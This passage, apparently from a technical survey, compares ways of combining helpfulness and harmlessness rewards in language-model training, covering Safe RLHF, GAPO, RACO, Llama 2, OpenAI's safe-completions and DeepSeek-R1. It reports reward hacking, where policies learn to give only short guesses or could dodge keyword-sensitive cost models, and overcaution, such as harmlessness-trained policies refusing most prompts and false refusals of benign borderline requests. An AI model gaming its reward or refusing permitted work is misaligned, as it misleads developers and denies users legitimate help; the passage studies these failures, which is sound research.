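Reward hacking can also arise from the way rewards are combined, even when the individual scores are accurate. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct final answer and another for a response under 200 tokens. They checked both directly, without a learned reward model. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, where success means that at least one of four responses was correct.

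| Reward used in training | Success (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4 | 310 |
| Equal weights | 22.0 | 9 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 21.3 | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 21.9 | 9 |
| Adjustable weights that enforce a limit | 22.2 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1 | 175 |

Four of the five combinations produced a policy that only guessed. The method with adjustable weights was adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues' approach, whose earlier success did not carry over to this setting.

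Even a small weight on brevity can cause trouble because the training algorithm, GRPO, normalises rewards among answers to the same prompt, which can magnify small differences. When every answer to a hard problem is wrong, GRPO pushes the policy strongly towards the short ones, however low the weight.

The rule in the last row avoids this by making credit for brevity conditional on correctness, much as Liu and colleagues recommend. With $p$ for correctness, $a$ for brevity and $\lambda$ for the extra credit, the reward is

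$$R = p\,\frac{1+\lambda a}{1+\lambda}$$

These tests set $\lambda$ to 1, so a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long one earns 0.5 and any wrong answer earns 0. To choose which reward comes first, Li and colleagues briefly train on each one alone and pick the one that changes the policy least, because they expect shortcuts to cause large changes. They picked correctness every time.

Harmlessness could become a similarly easy reward, since a flat refusal often earns it. If helpfulness counted only when an answer was harmless, harmful answers would earn nothing, but a refusal would still earn 0.5. A policy whose attempts were helpful and harmless 40% of the time, and harmful otherwise, would earn 0.4 on average, so it would do better by refusing. At 60%, it would do better by answering. Raising $\lambda$ lowers the reward for refusing, so the developer still has to set a trade-off. Li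 and colleagues note that their method assumes one reward is primary, and they leave cases with several primary rewards for future work.

### Putting harm to the test

None of these policy tests measures harm separately. In the SMORM comparison, GPT-4o's instructions list harmlessness alongside accuracy, creativity and other qualities, but specify one overall score. The Energy-Based Reward Model's PPO test also used a single gold score.

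A learned harm score can contain errors that a policy could exploit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that the cost model from *Safe RLHF* responds to keywords more than meaning, and heavily penalises some answers just for containing certain terms. A policy trained against such a model could lower its cost by avoiding those terms while giving the same dangerous advice, or by refusing innocent questions that require them. The paper, which proposes a replacement for the cost model, supports this criticism with examples where the model's scores differed from experts' judgments. These examples show a weakness but do not measure how far a policy would exploit it.

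A direct test would use two gold models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, and track both scores as optimisation continues. It could compare a mixed reward model, a model with two outputs and two separate models, all trained on the same pairs with the same labels. Running the two-output model once with only its overall score and once with both scores would show whether any protection against reward hacking came from the shared training or from the combination rule.

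## Training comparisons of weights, limits and conflict-aware updates

Training on separate scores for helpfulness and harm requires turning them into a single update to the policy at every step. The simplest method is a weighted sum with fixed weights. Researchers have compared it with limits on harm, nonlinear sums, and methods that adjust each goal's gradient. Most of them measured both helpfulness and harm in the trained policy, though sometimes with the same reward models used to train it.

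### A limit that adjusts the weight

*Safe RLHF*, a 2023 paper from Peking University, introduced the reward-and-cost design. The policy maximises average reward while keeping average cost under a limit.

The reward model uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model also learns from the safe-or-unsafe labels, which supply the zero point that a limit needs. For a pair in which raters found answer $y_w$ more harmful than answer $y_l$, its loss is

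$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $s$ is +1 for an answer that crowdworkers marked harmful and −1 for one they marked safe. The first term ranks the two answers. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, as if raters had compared each answer with an imaginary one on the boundary between harmful and safe. An answer with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss if its label is "harmful" and 2.13 if its label is "safe". On test data, the sign of the cost matched the crowdworkers' label for 95.6% of answers in the first round of training and for about 85% in the next two.

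During training, the policy's reward is effectively $(R - \lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$, where $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the cost and $\lambda$ is a multiplier that changes as training goes on. With $\bar C_k$ for a moving average of recent costs and $\ell$ for the limit, each update is

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C_k - \ell)$$

In the third round, $\lambda$ started at 1, $\alpha$ was 0.04 and the limit was −3. If the average cost is 2, which is 5 above the limit, $\ln\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.2, $\lambda$ rises to 1.22, and the share of the reward that concerns harm goes from 50% to 55%. If the policy then improves until its average cost is −5, which is 2 below the limit, $\ln\lambda$ falls by 0.04 × 1.22 × 2, or about 0.10. This lowers $\lambda$ to 1.11 and the share for harm to 53%. The weight on harm keeps falling while the average cost is below the limit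 and rises again if the cost goes above it.

The team started from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, and ran the procedure three times. Each round used new answers, new labels and new scoring models, and from the second round the researchers also attacked the policy and added the prompts that succeeded. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final policy's. In pairwise comparisons by people, the final policy scored 364 Elo points above Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 above it for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of the time. The new data and added prompts contributed to these large gains, along with the limit.

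In a separate experiment to test the limit, the researchers trained policies on $R - \nu C$ with seven fixed values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100, and GPT-4 compared the results with Alpaca's answers. When $\nu$ was 0.5 or lower, or 5 or higher, the policy improved on either helpfulness or harmlessness but got worse on the other. Policies trained with values of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

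In theory, a fixed weight should be able to match the limit, because if $\lambda$ settled at 1.5, the ideal policy would be the same as for a fixed $\nu$ of 1.5. Safe RLHF's advantage could come from varying the weight during training, which might keep the policy from going too far on one goal early on. It could also come from gaps between the seven fixed weights tested, which included nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. The fixed reward as written also lacks the division by $1+\lambda$, so a large $\nu$ weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

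Both kinds of label used to train the cost model seem to matter. When the team used an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. Without the safe-or-unsafe labels, the method would revert to fixed weights. The team also trained a policy with ordinary RLHF on single overall preferences. It became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. As in Ji and colleagues' comparison, the two methods differed in their labels, number of scores and combination rule.

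### When the policy already meets the limit

A multiplier that responds to the limit may do little to reduce harm when the starting policy already meets that limit. This happened when Li and colleagues ran Safe RLHF as a baseline for Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO). They set the limit at 0 and started from Mistral-7B-SFT, whose average cost on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts was already −1.78, even though the cost model rated 31% of its answers harmful. After training, helpfulness had risen from 2.33 to 5.02, but the average cost was −1.83 and the share of harmful answers was 32%.

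Li and colleagues suspect that the weight on harmlessness ($\lambda$) fell too quickly for training to improve harmlessness. The arithmetic supports them, since with their settings ($\lambda$ starting at 1 and $\alpha$ at 0.01), a constant average cost of −1.8 would lower $\lambda$ to about 0.36 after 100 updates. But the method did keep the average cost within the limit, because very safe answers offset the third that were harmful. A limit of −3, which the Peking University team used in its later rounds, would have kept training pushing towards harmlessness. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that developers need to choose the limit for each starting model than that limits work badly.

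Several later methods change the limit on expected cost. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces it with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. SafeDPO pursues the Safe RLHF objective with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's method, LARA, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during text generation.

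### Rewarding answers that are good on both goals

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* derives its log-sigmoid transformation from the goal of training a model to give good answers. An answer counts as good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r$ and $r_{\text{ref}}$ are the scores of the answer and the reference.

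Suppose the aim is a policy that writes what the starting model would write, given that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule, this policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by its chance of being good. KL-penalised training on a reward $u$, with $\beta$ at 1, multiplies the starting probability by $e^u$. The two policies are the same if

$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

With two goals, the aim becomes an answer that is good on both. If, for a given prompt and answer, the judgement on one goal is independent of the judgement on the other, the chance of passing both is the product of the two chances. The reward is its logarithm:

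$$u = \log\sigma(h - h_{\text{ref}}) + \log\sigma(s - s_{\text{ref}})$$

One of the paper's examples compares an answer that beats the reference 90% of the time on each goal with an answer that wins 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw scores, measured from the references, sum to 4.39 for both answers, so training on that sum would treat them alike. But the chance of being good on both goals is 0.81 for the first answer and about 0.45 for the second. Training on the transformed sum would multiply the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by about 1.8.

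The transformation also limits how much the policy can gain from improving an answer that is already good. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on raw scores raises the probability of the second relative to the first by a factor of about 10, even though few people would notice the difference. With the transformed reward, the factor is only 1.01. This should reduce reward hacking, because a reward model is unlikely to distinguish such answers reliably.

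The references now set the trade-off between the two goals, as the weights did, so a developer still has to decide how much harmlessness is enough. With both references at 1.0, the full sink answer from the opening example (3.0 for helpfulness, 1.0 for harmlessness) has a 0.44 chance of being good on both goals, and the partial answer (1.0 and 1.8) has a 0.34 chance. Raising the harmlessness reference to 3.0 reverses the order: the partial answer's chance becomes 0.116 and the full answer's becomes 0.105.

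To test the method, the researchers trained one reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and another on its harmlessness comparisons, and used both in every run. For the baseline, they tried nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best. An answer counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both goals, as scored by a larger reward model not used in training. The transformed sum had a higher success rate at every distance from the starting model. The gap was widest far from the starting model, where the baseline's success rate fell, a sign of reward hacking.

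The transformed sum also did better with best-of-n, up to 191 candidates. This is the most useful part of the result because best-of-n does not train the policy, so differences in how well PPO ran cannot explain the improvement. The selected answers were better because the researchers combined the same two scores differently.

"Better" here means above the median on both goals, which is close to what the transformed sum maximises but not what a weighted sum does. A developer willing to accept slightly more risk for much more help would measure success differently. The larger reward model also learned from the same preference data as the two smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors. Because of the tension between the goals, the researchers trained only on prompts from the helpfulness collection, which leaves out the conversations where crowdworkers tried to provoke harm.

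A smaller experiment on helpfulness alone tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, because a constant for each prompt cancels out. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference score of 0 for every prompt made the results worse, because scores on different prompts have no common zero.

### Twelve principles and seven rules

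*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) divided the judgement more finely, into 12 principles that included factuality, toxicity, conciseness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of answers on each principle. Williams trained a separate preference model on each set of comparisons, then used PPO to train the policy on the combined scores. The baseline used a single preference model, trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons under more general principles sampled from the "constitution" that Anthropic had written for its own models.

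Crowdworkers talked with two policies based on Llama-2-7B and preferred the one trained on 12 scores by a large margin. GPT-4-Turbo also preferred the multi-score policies, although their advantage shrank as the models grew. In another test, Williams trained a Llama-2-7B policy with 12 preference models based on GPT-2-medium, which has about a twentieth as many parameters as Llama-2-7B. People rated this policy about as highly as the one trained with a single Llama-2-7B preference model.

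Williams tried combining the scores using a weighted sum, the minimum, a softened minimum, a low quantile, the median, a geometric mean and an average with a penalty for disagreement. Every rule produced a much better policy than the single preference model did, but the differences between the rules were "indistinguishable from noise". Williams made this comparison only for GPT-2-medium.

This null result probably doesn't extend to helpfulness and harm. Some of the 12 principles were fairly strongly correlated, and an answer that is better on ten of them will usually win under a sum, a median or a geometric mean. These rules select different answers when a higher score on one objective comes with a lower score on another, as with answers A, B and C earlier. The test also measured only overall preference, so two policies could have made different trade-offs and still received the same win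 rate.

The experiment also doesn't show that 12 scores are better than one for a given set of labels, because the single model learned from answers to a different and vaguer question. The weighted sum had the further advantage that Williams fitted its weights to human preferences. That can't explain the whole result, because the minimum and the median did just as well without fitted weights.

Only the sycophancy model received a negative fitted weight, which means that people in the dataset tended to prefer the more sycophantic answer. A single score would have hidden this preference, but a developer with separate scores can set the weight to zero without collecting new labels. This slightly lowers accuracy on the dataset but may bring the policy closer to what the developer wants.

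### Adjusting the gradients

Limits and transformed sums still give the policy one reward. Conflict-aware methods calculate a separate gradient for each goal before combining them. Each gradient is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that improves its goal fastest. Two gradients conflict if following one makes the other goal worse.

For example, suppose a policy has two parameters. Its helpfulness gradient is (4, 0) and its harmlessness gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). The table shows each method's update direction and how fast helpfulness and harmlessness would change along it.

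| Method | Direction | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the gradients | (1.70, 0.40) | +6.80 | −0.70 |
| MGDA | (0.12, 0.68) | +0.47 | +0.47 |
| GAPO, dividing by length | (0.20, 0.40) | +0.80 | +0.20 |
| GAPO, dividing by length squared | (0.12, 0.12) | +0.47 | +0.03 |
| RACO with equal weights | (1.28, 0.96) | +5.12 | 0.00 |

The plain average makes harmlessness worse because the helpfulness gradient is four times as long. Lu and Jiang's covariance result describes the same effect in terms of scores. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead uses the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. While both goals can still improve together, this direction improves them at the same rate. But it tends to follow the shorter gradient, which may belong to a goal with little room left to improve.

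GAPO divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before finding the shortest average. Both goals still improve, but the one with the longer gradient improves faster. Dividing by length also makes the step independent of the units of the reward scores, which is not true of MGDA or the squared-length version. For example, multiplying every helpfulness score by 10 makes its gradient 10 times as long without changing its direction, and dividing by length cancels the change.

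These guarantees hold for very small steps and exact gradients. To save memory, Li and colleagues calculated gradients only for the policy's last layer and used them to weight the two goals when updating the whole network. A direction that improves both goals in the last layer may not improve both across the whole network.

The next table gives their results on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. Harmlessness is again the negative of the cost, and the last column is the percentage of answers that the cost model rated harmless.

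| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6 |
| GAPO, dividing by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8 |
| GAPO, dividing by length squared | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2 |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA and Safe RLHF on both goals. The policy trained only on harmlessness got the highest harmlessness score by refusing most prompts. These scores came from the same reward and cost models used in training, so a policy that had learned to exploit the models' errors would also score well. As a check, GPT-4o compared the policies with the starting model on 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. The version of GAPO that divides by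 length again did better than Safe RLHF on both, but the version with squared lengths did much worse than the table suggests.

Li and colleagues also tested fixed weights, which the table omits, against P-GAPO, a variant that lets the developer choose the trade-off by dividing each gradient by its length and then taking a weighted sum. P-GAPO mostly did better when the helpfulness weight was 0.4 or 0.6, while fixed weights did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Both did better than averaging the parameters of the two single-goal policies. P-GAPO no longer guarantees that both goals improve. In the example above, a helpfulness weight of 0.8 gives the direction (0.68, 0.16), along which harmlessness falls at a rate of 0.28. The results suggest that rescaling gradients helps when a developer cares about both goals roughly equally, but this comparison also used the same scoring models for training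 and testing.

### Correcting a weighted sum

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RACO, which uses no reward models. It calculates a separate DPO loss for each goal from that goal's preference pairs. It starts with the weighted sum of the gradients and adds a correction towards the goal that would otherwise improve least. A constant $c$ sets the length of the correction as a fraction of the weighted sum's length. In the two-parameter example, a $c$ of 0.4 is just enough to stop harmlessness from falling, and helpfulness still improves at three quarters of its original rate.

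The correction can give too much weight to the goal the developer considers less important. Suppose a developer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, but the algorithm computes a correction that is 30% helpfulness and 70% harmlessness. RACO caps each share at the developer's weight, which leaves 0.3 and 0.2, so the correction becomes 60% helpfulness and 40% harmlessness. In an experiment on summaries with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this clipping improved the results on both goals. Clipping made the most difference when the weights were unequal.

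For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained policies on the same losses with fixed weights and no correction. They also tested AMoPO, another method that learns from preference pairs without a reward model. In the summary task, the goals were quality and brevity, and 60% of the pairs had a different winner for each goal. With unequal weights, these two methods generally improved the favoured goal at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. They measured how strongly the policy favoured the winning summary in 2,000 held-out pairs. This measure avoids reward-model errors but doesn't test the summaries that the policy writes itself.

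To test the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, the team trained Qwen and Gemma models with about 4 billion parameters on BeaverTails. Two scoring models rated the answers at five weightings of the two goals, and RACO generally reached better combinations of scores than either competing method. When harmlessness was weighted heavily, RACO's policies were slightly less harmless than the others but much more helpful.

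GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, also compared RACO's answers with each competitor's. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons, depending on the model and the competitor. At equal weights, its win rate was slightly below 50% in three of eight cases. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts in which ties count as half a win. With so few prompts, a result within about 11 points of 50% could easily be due to chance, and only four of the eight results at the 0.8 weight clearly fall outside that range.

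Chen and colleagues prove that any point where RACO settles is also a stationary point of the fixed weighted loss, where that loss has no slope. RACO therefore keeps the weighted sum as its goal. A neural network's loss has many stationary points, and training usually stops before it reaches one, so a better update method can still produce a better policy. But part of the gain may come from tuning. The researchers chose $c$ separately for different groups of models, from 0.4 to 0.8, and training with plain fixed weights has no such setting.

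### One score or two

These experiments mostly compare ways of using several signals, so they don't settle whether training separate scores is better than training one. The table lists what each experiment changed.

| Comparison | What changed | Who or what judged the policies |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF*: limit or fixed weights | How training sets the weight | GPT-4 |
| *Safe RLHF*: separate or overall labels | Labels, number of scores and combination rule | GPT-4 |
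| *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* | Combination rule | A larger reward model trained on the same preference data |
| Williams: 12 models or one | Questions, number of scores and combination rule | People and GPT-4-Turbo, on overall preference |
| Li and colleagues: P-GAPO or fixed weights | Gradient update | The reward and cost models used in training |
| Chen and colleagues: RACO or fixed weights | Gradient update | Two scoring models |

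No row in the table changes only the number of scores. To test that change alone, a researcher could train a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model on their respective labels and add their scores with fixed weights. The researcher would then train one mixed reward model on both sets of labels, weighted in the same proportions, and use PPO with the same settings to train one policy on the summed score and another on the mixed model's score.

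The choice of prompts also affects how much any method can improve. *Safe RLHF* gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Raters are supposed to find the fuller answer more helpful and the refusal less harmful, so no way of combining gradients can produce an answer that rates best on both. A test with many such prompts will show a trade-off however well the policy is trained. Li and colleagues avoided this in their GPT-4o check by measuring helpfulness on ordinary prompts and harmlessness on dangerous ones. But a policy could do well on both sets by answering whatever looks ordinary and refusing whatever looks dangerous, and still handle ambiguous prompts badly, such as a question about picking locks.

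## Evidence from deployed assistants

Developers of deployed assistants have more preference data than most research groups and can test on real users' requests. But they change many things from one model to the next and disclose only part of what they did. Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek have each described how they rewarded a released assistant for helpfulness and harmlessness, and each combined the two differently.

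### Llama 2's two reward models

For Llama 2, Meta gave annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model for each. *Llama 2* explains that one model would struggle to do well on both goals because it would have to learn which prompts are attempts to provoke harm as well as which answer is better. The table gives the accuracy (%) of both models on held-out comparisons.

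| Reward model | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic helpfulness | Anthropic harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 71.0 |
| Safety | 56.2 | 64.5 | 55.4 | 74.7 |

Each model did best on its own goal, as Meta expected, but the helpfulness model came within two points of the safety model on Meta's safety comparisons. Its training data included some safety comparisons, so it was partly a mixed reward model, and mixing did little harm to its performance. The gap was wider where annotators had called one answer significantly better on safety. There, the safety model was right 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%, so the safety model made a little over half as many errors.

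During reinforcement learning, Meta used one score or the other. With $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the reward was

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta then converted this number back to an unbounded scale and standardised it, so that it would balance properly with the KL penalty. It used this reward for PPO, which it added after several rounds of rejection sampling.

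Even with separate models, Meta still had to recognise risky prompts, because the rule depends on tags that Meta attached to the prompts in its dataset. Meta tested the threshold of 0.15 on its safety test set, where answers were labelled safe or unsafe. Of the answers that scored below the threshold, 89% were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer that scored above the threshold would receive its full helpfulness score.

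A post in the Interconnects newsletter argued that Meta's way of combining the models needed work, because it was unclear what should happen when an answer is very helpful but unsafe. The rule does cover this case, but the reward can change abruptly. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.95 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, and 0.95 if its safety score is 0.16. A tiny error in the safety model can therefore determine whether training encourages or discourages the answer.

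### More safety data, more false refusals

Meta also tested how adding safety data affects helpfulness. It trained six versions of the model, holding the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and varying the safety data from none to all of about 100,000 examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose sharply and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed the same, which Meta's researchers attribute to the large amount of helpfulness data.

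When the researchers talked to the models, however, they noticed that the ones with more safety training answered some questions more cautiously. They trained a classifier to detect refusals of harmless prompts, which Meta calls false refusals. Even with all the safety data, the model falsely refused only about 0.05% of the ordinary helpfulness prompts. It falsely refused a much larger share of 210 borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but are not, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The rate rose on both sets as Meta added safety data.

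An average helpfulness score can stay flat while an assistant gets worse at the prompts where helpfulness and harmlessness are hardest to reconcile, because those prompts are rare in an ordinary test set. Meta also used its own reward models to produce the average scores, which is another reason to give the false refusals more weight. The experiment varied only the amount of data, so it doesn't show whether the two reward models or the switching rule made false refusals more or less common.

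Meta also used the separate safety score to filter training examples. To produce safer answers, it put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a risky prompt, then trained the model to give the resulting answer without the instruction. The instruction could make an already good answer vague and full of generic warnings, so Meta kept the new answer only when the safety model scored it higher than the original. A mixed reward model could also have compared the two answers, but its score would have combined any improvement in safety with any loss of helpfulness.

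### Meta's later models

Meta judged Llama 3's safety training by how often the model violated the safety policy and how often it refused harmless requests. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta included adversarial and borderline prompts in the preference data for DPO. DPO uses no separate reward model, so no formula combines helpfulness and safety scores at that stage. The adversarial pairs train the model when to refuse, and the borderline pairs train it when to answer. Their proportions weight safety against helpfulness, as they do in a reward model trained on mixed data.

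Meta has published less about how it trained Llama 4. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of what Meta has published, lists light supervised fine-tuning, online reinforcement learning and light DPO. Those stages could use one reward or several. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, and *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists its training data and methods as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Meta still trains separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

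### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI used to train its assistants to either comply fully or refuse, based on the user's prompt. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this works for openly malicious requests but fails for dual-use ones, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A model that decides from apparent intent may give full instructions when a request sounds innocent but refuse the same information when it sounds suspicious. Their alternative, safe-completion training, evaluates the answer instead of the prompt. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company used it for both the reasoning and the chat models in GPT-5.

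One reward model gives an answer a safety score $s$ and another gives it a helpfulness score $h$, both from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 if the answer fully complies with OpenAI's policy for that kind of request and 0 if it is a severe or definite violation. Borderline and minor violations fall in between. The reward is the product

$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer gets a high helpfulness score if it does well on either direct or indirect helpfulness. Direct helpfulness is how well the answer does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it serves the user's wider goals and well-being, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

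Yuan and colleagues mention questions about how car thieves steal cars. OpenAI's policy now allows the assistant to answer these with a broad overview of well-known techniques. The scores below are invented to show how the product would differ between replies.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Instructions with some steps missing | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
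| Broad overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Working instructions get no reward, however helpful they are, and a bare refusal gets little because it is nearly useless. The policy does best by giving an overview or, if even that would be unsafe, by refusing and offering advice.

This design depends on indirect helpfulness. Without it, every refusal would score close to zero, hardly better than the working instructions. If the safety model mistakenly gave such instructions a score of 1 one time in five, they would average 0.18 and outscore the bare refusal, but not the refusal with advice, which scores 0.50.

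Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly keeping to the safety policy, but the product enforces the policy less strictly. If the incomplete instructions had a safety score of 0.8, their reward would be 0.64, higher than the overview's, even though only the overview fully complies. A strict limit would rule the instructions out. The difference matters only for minor violations, and how much it matters depends on how steeply the safety score falls with severity.

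Safe-completion training also changed the supervised stage that precedes reinforcement learning. In this stage, OpenAI shows a reasoning model the relevant safety policy along with the prompt and records its reasoning and answer. It then trains the assistant to produce both without seeing the policy. In the earlier version of this method, the reasoning model could only comply or refuse, whereas it now chooses between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The test is now whether an answer would make wrongdoing materially easier, rather than whether the user asked for advice on it.

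### Two comparisons with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two pairs of models. The first pair was a controlled comparison in a setup like that of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Both models had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. The second pair consisted of two released models, o3 with refusal training and GPT-5 Thinking with safe-completion training, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability. OpenAI also reports the second comparison in its GPT-5 system card.

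The prompts were roughly 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, marked each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the safe answers from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

| User's intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness of safe answers | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3: safety |
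|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Gain |
| Dual-use | Gain | Small gain | Gain of 9 percentage points |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | Gain of 10 percentage points |

GPT-5 Thinking's safe answers were also more helpful than o3's for all three kinds of intent. The one setback in the controlled pair was that the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues argue that these extra failures were probably less serious.

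The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is partly due to the rating scale. A bare refusal gets 1, an answer that offers safety information gets 2, and one that offers useful alternatives gets 3. Safe-completion training rewards a model for replacing bare refusals with the latter two kinds of answer. The replies may well be better, but a scale that gave full marks to a polite refusal of a malicious request would show no gain.

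Leaving out unsafe answers also affects the helpfulness averages. If a refusal-trained model gives full instructions for half of the dangerous prompts and refuses the other half, only the refusals count towards its average helpfulness on those prompts. This is a reasonable way to avoid rewarding harmful help, but it means the two models' averages cover different sets of answers.

Severity matters too, because two models with the same number of unsafe answers can differ greatly in how much harm those answers could do. A grader that did not see OpenAI's policy sorted the unsafe answers into four levels, by how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. In both pairs, safe-completion training moved unsafe answers from the high and moderate levels towards the low and negligible ones. High-severity answers fell most clearly on malicious prompts.

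In a separate test using 620 prompts related to biological risk, safety was the same in the controlled pair and helpfulness rose by about half a point. Among GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave unsafe answers less often, so the total amount of serious harm fell by more than those percentages suggest.

Human reviewers then compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five of them judged each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote each answer.

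| Model | Answers judged safe (%) | Judged more helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87 | 30 |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90 | 53 |
| o3 | 85 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90 | 56 |

Safe-completion training also reduced the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the released pair. Reviewers again favoured the models with safe-completion training when asked which answer better balanced being helpful and avoiding harm. These are the study's most convincing results because they do not rely on an OpenAI model's judgement or on OpenAI's definition of safety. Reviewers still considered about one in ten of the safe-completion models' answers unsafe.

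The controlled pair is good evidence that safe-completion training as a whole works better than refusal training, but it isn't evidence that multiplying two scores works better than adding them or setting a limit, because the models also differed in their supervised stage. Training on high-level answers could have produced much of the improvement before reinforcement learning began. If the refusal model was trained on the older policy on illicit behaviour, the two models were also trained with different definitions of harm. To isolate the effect of multiplication, OpenAI would have to start from one supervised model, keep both reward models and change only the formula that combines their scores. OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own systems, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

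### One prompt, different rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes DeepSeek's reasoning model, presents another design with two reward models. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. It trained the safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe, so the safety score has a natural boundary between the two. DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either a helpfulness or a safety dataset, and the matching reward model scored the answers. DeepSeek never added the two scores, so they did not need a common scale.

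The helpfulness model scored only the response's final summary, so that scoring would interfere less with the reasoning. The safety model scored the reasoning too, because harmful content can appear there even when the summary is harmless. OpenAI's two reward models score only the final answer.

The next table applies the three developers' rules to three of the replies about car theft, with the same invented scores.

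| Rule | Working instructions | Broad overview | Bare refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama 2, tagged prompt | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, untagged prompt | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, safety prompt | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, helpfulness prompt | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

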